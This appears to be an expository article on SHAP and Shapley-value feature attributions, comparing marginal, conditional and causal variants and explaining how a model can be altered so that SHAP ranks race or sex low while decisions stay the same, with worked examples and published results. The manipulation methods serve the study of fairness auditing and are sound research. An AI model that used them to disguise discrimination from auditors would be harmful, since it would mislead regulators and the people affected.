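# Causal Shapley values and whether a causal graph stops models from fooling SHAP

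## What does SHAP compute, and what does it do with the features it leaves out?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called a feature attribution, for its share in that prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

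Auditors can use these attributions to check whether a lender's model relies on race or gender. If it does, the attribution for that feature should be large. But a developer can build a model that relies on the feature and still gets an attribution near zero for it. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) proposed a variant that uses a causal graph, a diagram of which features cause which others. They wanted explanations that fit the way people reason about causes. They did not aim to prevent cheating, though one might hope that the graph helps. Both the weakness and the hoped-for fix depend on how SHAP replaces the values of features it treats as unknown.

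### Dividing up a refusal

A bank's model turns down a loan applicant, and she wants to know why. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, treat this case as typical of what people want from feature attribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model predicts the probability of default from two inputs, income and existing debt. The average prediction over all applicants is 20%, and the prediction for this applicant is 50%. The task is to divide the extra 30 percentage points between her income and her debt.

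Suppose also that the model's output would be 30% if only her income were known, and 25% if only her debt were known. If we reveal income first, the output rises by 10 points, from 20% to 30%, and debt then adds the other 20. If we reveal debt first, it adds only 5 points, and income then adds 25. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both. Income gets (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5 points and debt gets (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, which add up to 30.

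For n features the procedure is the same with more orderings. A coalition S is a set of features whose actual values count as known, and the value function v(S) is the average model output when only those features are known. The attribution for feature i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R_i\cup\{i\})-v(S^R_i)\right]$$

where R runs over all n! orderings and $S^R_i$ is the set of features that come before i in ordering R. Many orderings put the same set in front of i. For a given S there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, so one can collect the equal terms and sum over coalitions instead:

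$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\,:\,i\notin S} w_s\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),\qquad w_s=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and s is the number of features in S. N will stand for the set of all features. With two features each weight is one half, and the formula for the first feature becomes

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\right]$$

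which is the loan calculation again. With three features, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write out, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining each of the two single features, and 1/3 for joining last. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features, and beyond that one samples coalitions.

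The Shapley value has four properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between this prediction and the average one.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null player: a feature that changes v(S) for no coalition S gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same attribution.

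No other rule has all four. Shapley needed only three axioms, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, because his wording of efficiency also covers null players.

All four properties concern v, not the model directly. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. Suppose the first is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for 10%. A person with the values (2, 2) gets an attribution of 0.1 for the first feature and 0.9 for the second, although the model treats the two identically. Sundararajan and Najmi, who devised the example, thought this violated symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply, rightly it seems, that the rarer value does more to explain why this person differs from the average, and that v is not symmetric here even though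 the model is.

### Running a model with inputs missing

The loan example took the figures of 30% and 25% as given, but no ordinary model produces them, because a function of income and debt has no output for income alone. Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. One older method trains a separate model for every subset of features. That requires 2ⁿ models for n features, and the attributions then describe all of these models together instead of the one that refused the applicant.

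SHAP uses the single model f for every subset S. It fixes the features in S at the applicant's values, draws the left-out features from some distribution, runs the model on each completed row and averages the outputs to get v(S). Whichever distribution is used, v(∅) is the average prediction and v(N) is the actual prediction. The choice of distribution therefore affects how the total, v(N) − v(∅), is divided among the features, but not the total itself.

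Write $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the left-out features, which vary at random. Marginal Shapley values use

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\right]$$

where the left-out features follow their usual joint distribution, whatever the known values are. Conditional Shapley values use

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\right]$$

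where the left-out features follow their distribution among cases that share the known values. If the applicant earns 18,000 a year, the marginal rule pairs that income with the debts of everyone in the data. The conditional rule pairs it with the debts of people who earn 18,000.

The marginal average is easy to estimate. We overwrite the features in S with the applicant's values in a few hundred rows of training data, run the model on each row and average the outputs. The conditional average requires the distribution of the left-out features for every possible set of known ones, which, as Aas and colleagues point out, we seldom know and have to estimate. When the features are independent, the two formulas agree.

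Correlation makes them part. Let X1 record membership of a group, 0 or 1, with half the population in each, and let X2 be a second feature that always equals X1 in the data. Model A outputs X1 and makes no use of X2. Janzing and colleagues work through exactly this case. For a person with X1 = X2 = 1 the results are:

| Filling rule | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
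| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The rows differ only in the value of v for the coalition that contains just X2. Under the marginal rule, setting X2 = 1 tells us nothing about X1, so X1 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the average output is still 1/2. Under the conditional rule, X2 = 1 implies X1 = 1, so the average output is 1. Switching from the marginal to the conditional rule therefore moves half of the credit from X1 to X2.

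Model A's formula does not contain X2, so X2 is a null player under the marginal rule, but it is not one under the conditional rule. Janzing and colleagues consider this a clear error in the conditional rule, while others consider it the rule's main advantage.

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model ignores even when the features are imperfectly correlated. Heskes and colleagues take a linear model f = βx₂ and two features with mean zero, where the expected value of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. The marginal attributions are 0 for the first feature and βx₂ for the second. The conditional attributions are ½αβx₁ and βx₂ − ½αβx₁, so less credit moves to the first feature as α approaches zero.

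Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, but approximated it with the marginal average, which is easier to compute, by assuming that features are independent. Two years later, Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average was the right concept in the first place, and they warned against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional average more closely. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) describe the marginal version as dominant in recent research and in the most widely used software.

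### Inputs that never occur

The marginal rule can run the model on combinations of feature values that no real person has. In the example above, every real person is either (0, 0) or (1, 1). To compute v({2}) for someone with X2 = 1, the marginal rule runs the model on (1, 1) half of the time and on (0, 1) the other half.

The data manifold is the region of inputs that do occur. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes it by supposing that a small number d of hidden factors generates n observed features, with little noise. A data point can then move in only d independent directions and remain realistic, so the features obey n − d constraints. The example has one hidden factor, two features and one constraint, X1 − X2 = 0. A row that combines one person's known values with another person's remaining values will generally break such constraints,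 which makes it an off-manifold input.

The effect is easy to see in images. Frye and colleagues take a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, keep the pixels of one coalition and fill in the rest from other images. The results are jumbles that no one would take for a digit. In a table of loan applicants, the unrealistic combinations are harder to notice, but they include impossible ones such as nineteen-year-olds with thirty years of employment.

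The conditional rule stays on the manifold by construction if the conditional distribution is estimated well. The marginal rule leaves the manifold whenever the known and left-out features depend on each other strongly enough. The model's outputs off the manifold don't affect its accuracy, because neither the training data nor the test data contain such rows, but they do affect v(S) and therefore the attributions.

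### Causal graphs, and a misleading word

Both rules look only at how features vary together. A causal graph adds the reason why they do. It has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Heskes and colleagues use the hire of bicycles as an example:

season → temperature → bike rentals

Season is a parent of temperature because an arrow runs directly from season to temperature. It is an ancestor of rentals because a chain of arrows leads from it to rentals. Two features can also vary together without either causing the other if they share a cause, called a confounder, which is often unmeasured. For example, Heskes and colleagues suggest that a genetic predisposition may cause both obesity and sleep apnoea.

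The graph matters because observing a value differs from setting it. A thermometer that shows 25 °C is good evidence of summer. Heating the street to 25 °C in January leaves the month as it was. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference: do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, where plain conditioning means that someone observes X to be x. In the bicycle example,

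$$P(\text{season}\mid do(\text{temperature}=25))=P(\text{season})$$

while P(season | temperature = 25) leans heavily towards summer. In the direction of the arrow the difference vanishes. If someone could set the season to winter, temperatures would follow the distribution they have in any observed winter.

There is a mechanical way to see this. When the graph has no loops and no confounders, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

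$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{temperature}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{rentals}\mid\text{temperature})$$

Intervening on temperature means deleting its factor and substituting the chosen value wherever temperature appears in the remaining factors, which leaves P(season) P(rentals | temperature = 25). The season keeps its ordinary distribution, and the distribution of rentals depends on the chosen temperature. When two features share a confounder, setting one doesn't change the other, however closely they move together in the data. The data alone don't determine which graph applies. Heskes and colleagues construct four graphs for two features, all with the same observed distribution, and intervening on the first feature changes the second in only some of them.

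The terms are easy to confuse here because Janzing and colleagues also justify their choice with the do-notation, but apply it to the program's inputs, which they distinguish from a person's true features. Entering a different temperature into a rental forecast changes neither the weather nor the season. Setting the inputs in S therefore leaves the other inputs at their usual distribution, and the average under do($X_S = x_S$) is just the marginal average. This argument made "interventional" a common name for marginal Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues apply the do-notation to the features in the world, so that setting the season does shift the temperature. They chose the word "causal" because "interventional" was already in use.

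| Shapley values | Left-out features follow | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | their usual distribution | "interventional" (Chen and colleagues), "off-manifold" (Frye and colleagues) |
| Conditional | their distribution in cases with the known values | "observational" (Chen and colleagues), "on-manifold" (Frye and colleagues) |
| Causal | the distribution that results from setting the known values in the world | none in common use |

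The terminology in the SHAP software perpetuates this confusion. Its explainer for tree-based models has an option named "interventional", which the documentation says handles dependent features according to "the rules dictated by causal inference", citing Janzing and colleagues. Since version 0.47, the default setting selects this option whenever the user supplies a background dataset. However, users cannot enter a causal graph, and the option computes marginal Shapley values.

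## How can a model hide a feature it relies on from SHAP?

Because the default option computes marginal Shapley values, an explanation can depend on the model's outputs for people who don't exist. Two models that agree on every real applicant get the same score in any accuracy test, but they can get different attributions if they disagree on impossible applicants.

### Two models that decide identically

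Model A outputs group membership X1 and ignores X2, the feature that always equals X1. Model B outputs X2 and ignores X1. In both models, an output of 1 means that the bank refuses the loan.

| Input (X1, X2) | Share of population | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both models refuse everyone in group 1 and accept everyone in group 0. They differ only in the last two rows, so no amount of data on real applicants would distinguish them.

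Take a person with X1 = X2 = 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the attributions have to divide a gap of 1/2. For model A the marginal rule gives all of it to X1, as we saw. For model B, start with the coalition that contains only X1. The rule fixes X1 at 1 and draws X2 from the population, so it runs the model on (1, 1) and (1, 0) equally often. The outputs are 1 and 0, and v({1}) = 1/2. For the coalition that contains only X2, it runs the model on (1, 1) and (0, 1). The output is 1 both times, and v({2}) = 1. With v(∅) = 1/2 and v({1,2}) = 1, the attributions for model B are

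$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)=\tfrac12$$

So the marginal values for (X1, X2) are (1/2, 0) under model A and (0, 1/2) under model B. An auditor who looks for group membership would flag model A and clear model B, although both models refuse the same people.

Nothing about these two models is special. Consider any model that outputs 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), and write a for its output on (1, 0) and b for its output on (0, 1). Then v({1}) = (1 + a)/2 and v({2}) = (1 + b)/2, which gives

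$$\phi_1=\tfrac14+\tfrac{a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac14-\tfrac{a-b}{4}$$

The behaviour on real people settles the sum of the two attributions and nothing else. How the sum divides depends on a and b, which no observation constrains. If the outputs are probabilities, the attribution for group membership can be anything from 0 to 1/2 without a change in a single real decision. If the outputs can be any number, so can the attribution. (The conditional rule never runs the model on the last two rows, so a and b do not affect it.)

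Frye and colleagues generalize this point. Each of the n − d constraints on the data can be written as an expression that equals zero for every real case. Adding any such expression to any of the model's n inputs changes the formula but not the output on real data. This gives n(n − d) independent ways to alter the model, or 380 for twenty features with one hidden factor.

Impossible rows are also a substantial part of the calculation. If ten features all copy the same binary variable, 1,022 of the 1,024 coalitions keep some features and leave out others. If both values of the variable are equally common, half of the rows for each of those coalitions are impossible.

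Real features are seldom exact copies of each other. Suppose X1 and X2 differ for one person in a hundred, and each is still 1 for half the population. Models A and B now disagree only about that one person in a hundred, so switching between them changes measured accuracy by at most one percentage point. The marginal attributions stay at (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). Weaker correlation makes the switch more visible, but the switch can still hide a feature with little change in accuracy even when the correlation is well short of perfect.

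Model B arguably hides nothing, since its formula doesn't contain X1 and an attribution of zero is correct about the formula. Frye and colleagues, using gender as their example, argue that two such models behave alike on the data and therefore have the same bias. Which view is right depends on what the auditor wants to know. But the first view doesn't apply to a model that uses the sensitive attribute in decisions about real people, even if SHAP assigns that attribute little credit.

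### The 2020 demonstration

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that such models are possible with real data and the standard SHAP software. They used three data sets:

- COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected, covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The sensitive attribute is race.
- Communities and Crime covers 1,994 communities in the United States, with the white share of the population as the sensitive attribute.
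- German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the sensitive attribute is gender.

For each data set, they started with a model whose decisions depended only on the sensitive attribute. They then made altered versions intended to keep the same decisions on real cases while causing SHAP to credit one or two decoys, innocuous features that the original model did not use. They set aside a tenth of each data set for testing. The table shows the share of cases in which SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive attribute first, and the share of decisions that matched the original model's.

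| Data set | Lost first place, one decoy | Lost first place, two decoys | Decisions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 85% | not tried | 80% |

Slack and colleagues attribute the lower figures for two decoys to the efficiency property, which fixes the total credit to be divided among the features. When two decoys share the credit, each gets less than a single decoy would, so any credit left for race is more likely to rank first.

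The last column affects how to interpret the others. The altered model for Communities and Crime changed one decision in four, so it did not discriminate quite as the original did, and some of the credit that moved to the decoy may have belonged there. The COMPAS result is the most convincing, since the model kept 91% of its decisions and race still dropped from first place in 84% of cases. A feature that loses first place can still keep a smaller share of the credit, as race does in the COMPAS explanation that Slack and colleagues print as an example.

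The test sets were also small. The one for German Credit had 100 applicants, a tenth of the dataset. The original models were extreme too, because a real lender's model would combine a sensitive attribute with legitimate ones. These limitations don't undermine the basic finding that a model can decide mostly by race while SHAP ranks another feature first.

The result did not depend on the exact background sample, the set of rows from which the software draws values for the left-out features. Slack and colleagues had prepared their COMPAS model for a sample of ten typical rows, but the result was the same with five or fifteen. LIME, which also explains a prediction by varying the inputs and observing the outputs, was easier to fool than SHAP.

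Other manipulations act on the background sample, the averaging or the encoding of features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) describe such manipulations in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, as do Yuan and Dasgupta (2024) in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*. Whether a causal graph helps against them is a separate question.

### Models that nobody tampered with

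Every model has some output on (1, 0) and (0, 1), even if nobody chose it. In the running example, the training algorithm determines that output. A linear regression with a penalty on large squared weights comes close to (X1 + X2)/2, which gives each feature an attribution of about 1/4. A decision tree needs only one of the two features, and its tie-breaking rule determines which, so it becomes model A or model B. All of these models fit the data equally or almost equally well. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) conclude more generally in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can have no error on the training and test data and still get Shapley values far from those of the true relationship, if it differs from that relationship elsewhere.

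In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) examined permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one column of the data and measures the loss of accuracy. Like SHAP, it creates unrealistic rows. They point out that in a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy yields pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

In one simulation, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions were trained on data from a known formula with ten features, two of them strongly correlated. In the forests and networks, the two correlated features ranked above three others that had the same weight in the formula, while the linear regressions gave the correct order. A forest's prediction for a region with no data is an average over the real cases that fall on the same side of the trees' splits, and these can be far away. Shuffling a feature's values therefore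 causes large jumps in the output, even if the feature has no influence on the outcome.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for SHAP itself from the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records on house values. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. For one house with a value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the tax rate an attribution of 448. The average value in the data is about 22.5, so all the attributions for this house had to add up to about 6.0 − 22.5 = −16.5, and those for the other features to about −464.5. SHAP had averaged over hypothetical versions of the house, and the regression predicted a value of −1,000 for one of them. Across the data set, the attributions for access to highways ran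 as low as about −400.

This was the most accurate of their three models, so good test results did not rule out the problem. But Borgonovo and colleagues found little effect of this kind overall for a neural network and a random forest on the same data. The products of features probably explain the difference, since a product can become very large when its two factors take values that never occur together.

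Sometimes the explanation is wrong even though the model's answer on an impossible row is sensible. Frye and colleagues generated artificial data with twenty features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two kinds of row without error. In their view, a correct explanation of an outlier gives those five features the five largest attributions. Marginal Shapley values failed this test in a quarter of cases with very little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. They combine known values from one row with left-out values from another, which tends to produce an outlier even when both rows are normal. The detector correctly flags the combination, but its answer is then used in v(S) as if it were about the original row.

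Image classifiers have a similar difficulty. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to output "dog" for any picture with many random black pixels. The paper notes that the explanation for a photograph of a dog may then largely reflect how the classifier handles black pixels.

Explanations therefore depend on which of several good models a developer happens to train. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models of different types on 24 data sets, in cases where both models gave the same yes-or-no answer. In about 35% of 93,510 comparisons, the models' SHAP feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings agreed well among tree-based models, but much less well between tree-based and linear ones. Impossible inputs don't explain all of this disagreement,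 however. SHAP divides up a model's score, and two models that both answer "yes" may have scores of 0.51 and 0.99, so some of the disagreement reflects real differences on real cases.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers interchangeable features, like X1 and X2 in the running example. It argues that their ranking is a coin flip even with unlimited data, because equally good models put them in opposite orders. Attributions were unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. The result is about differences between equally good models, and doesn't mean that one deployed model's attributions change from day to day. But an auditor usually sees only the deployed model. If race gets a low marginal attribution, the auditor can't tell from that number alone whether training happened to favour a correlated feature or the developer arranged it.

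## Do Shapley values that follow the data distribution solve the problem?

Conditional Shapley values keep impossible applicants out of the calculation. If we could compute them exactly, models A and B would get the same explanation. But that explanation gives credit to features that a model's formula does not contain, and in practice we can usually only estimate it.

### Why equal behaviour gives equal attributions

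Suppose two models give the same output for every combination of feature values that occurs. For a given applicant, the conditional v(S) is the average output over real people who share her values for the features in S. Each of these people gets the same output from both models, so the two averages are equal. This holds for every coalition S, and the attributions depend only on these averages, so both models get the same attributions.

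In the running example, the conditional attributions for a person in group 1 were (1/4, 1/4) under model A. Model B gives every real person the same output as model A does, so its attributions are also (1/4, 1/4). An auditor who checks the attribution for group membership now finds that it is nonzero in both models.

Frye and colleagues show that the trick behind model B is general. If a constraint holds in the data, a developer can solve it for the sensitive attribute, x₁ = Ψ(x₂, …, xₙ), and substitute the right-hand side wherever x₁ appears in the model. The new formula does not contain x₁, so the marginal attribution of x₁ drops to zero, but every decision on real data stays the same. Applying this substitution to model A with the constraint x₁ = x₂ gives model B. The substitution leaves the conditional attributions unchanged.

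The result also nearly holds when X1 and X2 occasionally differ. Suppose again that they differ for one person in a hundred. For someone with X1 = X2 = 1, the conditional attributions are (0.255, 0.245) under model A and (0.245, 0.255) under model B, while the marginal ones still change from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2).

### Hiding sex in census data

Frye and colleagues tried this on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a neural network to predict from 13 features whether a person earned more than $50,000. It was right for 85% of the test cases, compared with about 76% for always giving the more common answer.

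They then trained the network further with a penalty for using sex. For each person, the penalty was proportional to how much the output changed when they switched only the recorded sex. The resulting network was as accurate as the original and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. The other features presumably carried enough information about sex to replace it.

Frye and colleagues compared the two networks by averaging each feature's attribution over many people. Each attribution explained the probability that the network gave to the person's true income class. The average marginal attribution for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the average conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

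This result is expected from the theory, but the test was mild. The penalty targeted the marginal rule, and nobody tried to fool the conditional one. The test also used only one data set and one sensitive attribute.

Conditional values also did much better than marginal ones on the artificial outliers, where Frye and colleagues knew the true distribution and didn't have to estimate it.

### Credit for features the model ignores

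Model A makes no use of X2, yet X2 gets half of the credit. Taufiq and colleagues consider this misleading, and they work out how the credit for an unused feature depends on how closely it follows the other. In their example, a fair coin Z determines X1, and X2 equals Z with probability p and 1 − Z otherwise. The model outputs X1. The conditional attribution for X2 is then

$$\phi_2=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\left(p-\tfrac12\right) & \text{if } x_2=1\\[2pt] \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12-p\right) & \text{if } x_2=0\end{cases}$$

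which is zero only when p = 1/2, that is, when X2 carries no information about X1. With p = 1 we are back at 1/4. With p = 0.9, a person with X1 = X2 = 1 gets 0.3 for X1 and 0.2 for X2. A person with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 gets 0.7 and −0.2, as if the second feature had counted in her favour.

An unused feature can even get the larger attribution. Taufiq and colleagues also tested a model that outputs the first of two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. For more than 30% of 500 data points, the conditional rule ranked the second feature above the first. Calculating by hand gives attributions of x₁ − 0.425x₂ for the first feature and 0.425x₂ for the second, so the unused feature ranks first whenever x₁ lies between 0 and 0.85x₂. This happens in about 32% of cases, and the proportion approaches one half as the correlation approaches 1.

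Their tests on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime are harder to interpret. These tests repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues, but with decoys that correlated with race. The conditional estimates ranked a decoy first more often than race. Exact conditional values could hardly have produced this, because if race alone determines the output and the output is 1, adding race to any coalition raises v(S) to 1. No other feature can raise it further, so race ranks at least joint first. Part of the result must therefore come from errors in the estimates, or from real cases in which the altered model did use the decoys.

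Sharing credit also lets a developer shrink an attribution without changing any decision. If k features all copy group membership, the first to join a coalition gets the whole 1/2 and the rest get nothing, so each averages 1/(2k) across all orderings. With ten copies, that is 0.05. The developer can leave nine of them out of the model's formula, as long as they are on its list of inputs. An auditor can recover the 1/2 by adding up all ten attributions, but only if she knows which features are copies.

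Accurate models raise a further problem. Frye and colleagues point out that as a model's predicted probability approaches the true one, the conditional v(S) approaches the probability of the outcome given the features in S, which doesn't depend on the model. They illustrate this with a random forest that predicts whether a person has taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and divided up the gains in accuracy from adding features. The results agreed with the conditional attributions for the single forest.

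So a high conditional attribution for race may mean only that race predicts the outcome in the data. For example, a lender's model might use only income, in a population where income differs between groups. If group membership is among the features analyzed, the conditional rule gives it credit. Frye and colleagues would call this a correct account of the information the model relies on. The lender could reply that the model would treat two people with the same income alike.

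### Two requirements that conflict

One might hope for a better attribution method that avoids both problems. We would want it to meet two requirements:

- A feature that the model's formula does not contain gets zero.
- Two models that give the same output in every real case get the same attributions.

Models A and B show that no method can meet both requirements and still divide up the whole prediction. Model A does not contain X2, so for the person with X1 = X2 = 1, X2 gets zero by the first requirement and X1 gets the full 1/2 by efficiency. Model A's attributions are therefore (1/2, 0). Model B does not contain X1, so by the same reasoning its attributions are (0, 1/2). These differ, but the second requirement makes them equal because the two models agree in every real case.

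Dropping the efficiency requirement does not help much. The attributions that A and B share would have to be zero for X2, because model A does not use it, and zero for X1, because model B does not use it, so nothing would explain the refusal.

The argument doesn't depend on the Shapley formula or on any rule for filling in left-out features, so it applies to every attribution method, including one with a causal graph. If the copies are imperfect, the contradiction becomes a trade-off. When X1 and X2 differ for one person in a hundred, A and B are no longer equivalent, but a method that meets the first requirement must still reverse its explanation for nearly everyone when the model's output changes for 1% of people.

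Marginal values meet the first requirement, and conditional values meet the second. An auditor who wants to detect a hidden feature needs conditional values, and has to accept that they will also give credit to some features the formula ignores.

### Estimating the conditional average

So far we have assumed that we know how the left-out features are distributed for each set of known values. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe about ten ways to estimate this distribution in their paper on *shapr*, a software package for conditional Shapley values. Four of the main approaches show what can go wrong.

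The simplest method is to average the model's output over people in the data who exactly match the known values. This works well for a few yes-or-no features, such as the ten drugs, but fails for features such as exact income. If nobody else in the data shares any of an applicant's values, only her row matches any non-empty coalition, so v(S) equals her prediction. The first feature to join then gets the whole gap between her prediction and the average. Each of the n features is first in 1/n of the orderings, so all get equal credit, whatever the model does.

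Aas and colleagues relax the match by giving more weight to people whose known values are closer to the applicant's, which avoids the collapse. But the method combines her known values with the remaining values of people who only resemble her, so it can again run the model on rows that don't occur.

A second approach assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which gives an exact formula for the distribution of the left-out features given the known ones. Jullum and colleagues recommend it for well-behaved data with a single peak, but it is risky for binary features. When X1 and X2 differ for one person in a hundred, their correlation is 0.98. Given X2 = 1, the method draws X1 from a normal distribution with mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.1. It therefore runs the model on group memberships such as 0.9 and 1.1, and a developer can freely choose the model's outputs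 for those values.

The third approach trains a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the first model's output from the known features alone. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional average, so a well-trained surrogate approximates v(S) directly. Frye and colleagues use one neural network for all coalitions and mark the left-out features with a special value.

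They also propose a generative model, which learns the data distribution and produces complete rows that fit the known values. One can reuse it for any model trained on the same data, whereas each new model needs its own surrogate.

Frye and colleagues compared the two by the mean squared difference between the model's output and the estimated v(S). A lower value is better, but it can't reach zero because the known features don't fully determine the output.

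| Data set | Marginal average | Generative model | Surrogate | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

The surrogate was better on all four data sets and needed about a tenth as many runs of the model. On the census data, the generative model improved on the marginal average by less than half as much as the surrogate did. The conditional values in the experiment on sex came from the generative model, so they were fairly rough estimates.

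Jullum and colleagues note that this measure ranks methods without showing how far the best one is from the truth, and that it measures errors in v(S), which can cancel out in the attributions. In a simulation study they cite, however, methods with a lower score tended to produce more accurate attributions.

In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh and colleagues find faults in both methods. When they trained the generative model on small colour photographs, it changed pixels it was supposed to treat as known, altering the colour of a truck's cab and of a bird, for example. When this happens, the estimate of v(S) is partly an average over cases that do not share the known values.

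Yeh and colleagues object that a surrogate flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly reproduces the exact-match estimate, including its collapse for rare values. They tested the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with a third, unrelated feature, on the data point (3, −3, 10). Even with 100,000 rows of data, a surrogate gave the unrelated feature more credit than the other two received on average. Few real applicants would be affected this badly, because the value 10 lies ten standard deviations from the mean. They also grant that strong limits on the surrogate's flexibility may prevent the collapse.

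They also criticize the surrogate for never using the model's outputs outside the training rows. The true conditional average does depend on realistic cases missing from the data. But ignoring those outputs is useful for an auditor. If two models agree on the training rows, they produce the same surrogate when it is trained the same way, so a developer can't change the surrogate by altering the model's outputs elsewhere.

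The SHAP software offers little help here. Its explainer for tree-based models has a "path-dependent" option that is meant to estimate conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues describe it as often severely biased. On the drug data, Frye and colleagues found that the option's results roughly followed the marginal values.

### Manipulation through rare cases

Yeh and colleagues make the stronger claim that even exact conditional values can be manipulated. They consider a different change to a model than Frye and colleagues do, so their claim does not necessarily contradict Frye and colleagues' result, though it seems to.

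Frye and colleagues consider models that agree in every real case. Yeh and colleagues allow models to disagree in real cases, provided that these are rare. They call a value function robust if there is a fixed number T such that, for all pairs of models f₁ and f₂ and every ε,

$$\max_x |f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{implies}\quad |v_1(S)-v_2(S)|\le T\varepsilon$$

for every coalition S, where p(x) is the density of the data at x. The outputs at x may thus differ by up to ε/p(x), which is a lot where data are scarce.

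Conditional values fail this test. Yeh and colleagues use two independent, normally distributed features and a model that outputs x₁. A slight variant of their proof adds a constant C to the output whenever x₂ exceeds 4, which happens for about one person in 32,000. For a person with x₁ = 0 and x₂ just above 4, v({2}) rises from 0 to C, however large C is. But her prediction also rises from 0 to C because of x₂, so the new attribution correctly describes the new decision without hiding anything.

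A developer might still alter the outputs for a few people in order to change the explanations of others. There is a simple limit to this. For models f and g, the difference between their conditional v(S) is the average of f − g over people who share the known values. Averaged over the whole population, the size of that difference cannot exceed the average size of f − g. An attribution is a weighted average of differences between two values of v, so

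$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_i^{f}(X)-\phi_i^{g}(X)|\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-g(X)|$$

The average change in a feature's attribution is at most twice the average change in the model's output for real people. Individual explanations can change more, especially for people with unusual values. But a developer cannot hide a feature in most people's explanations without visibly changing the outputs. The marginal rule has no such limit, as A and B show.

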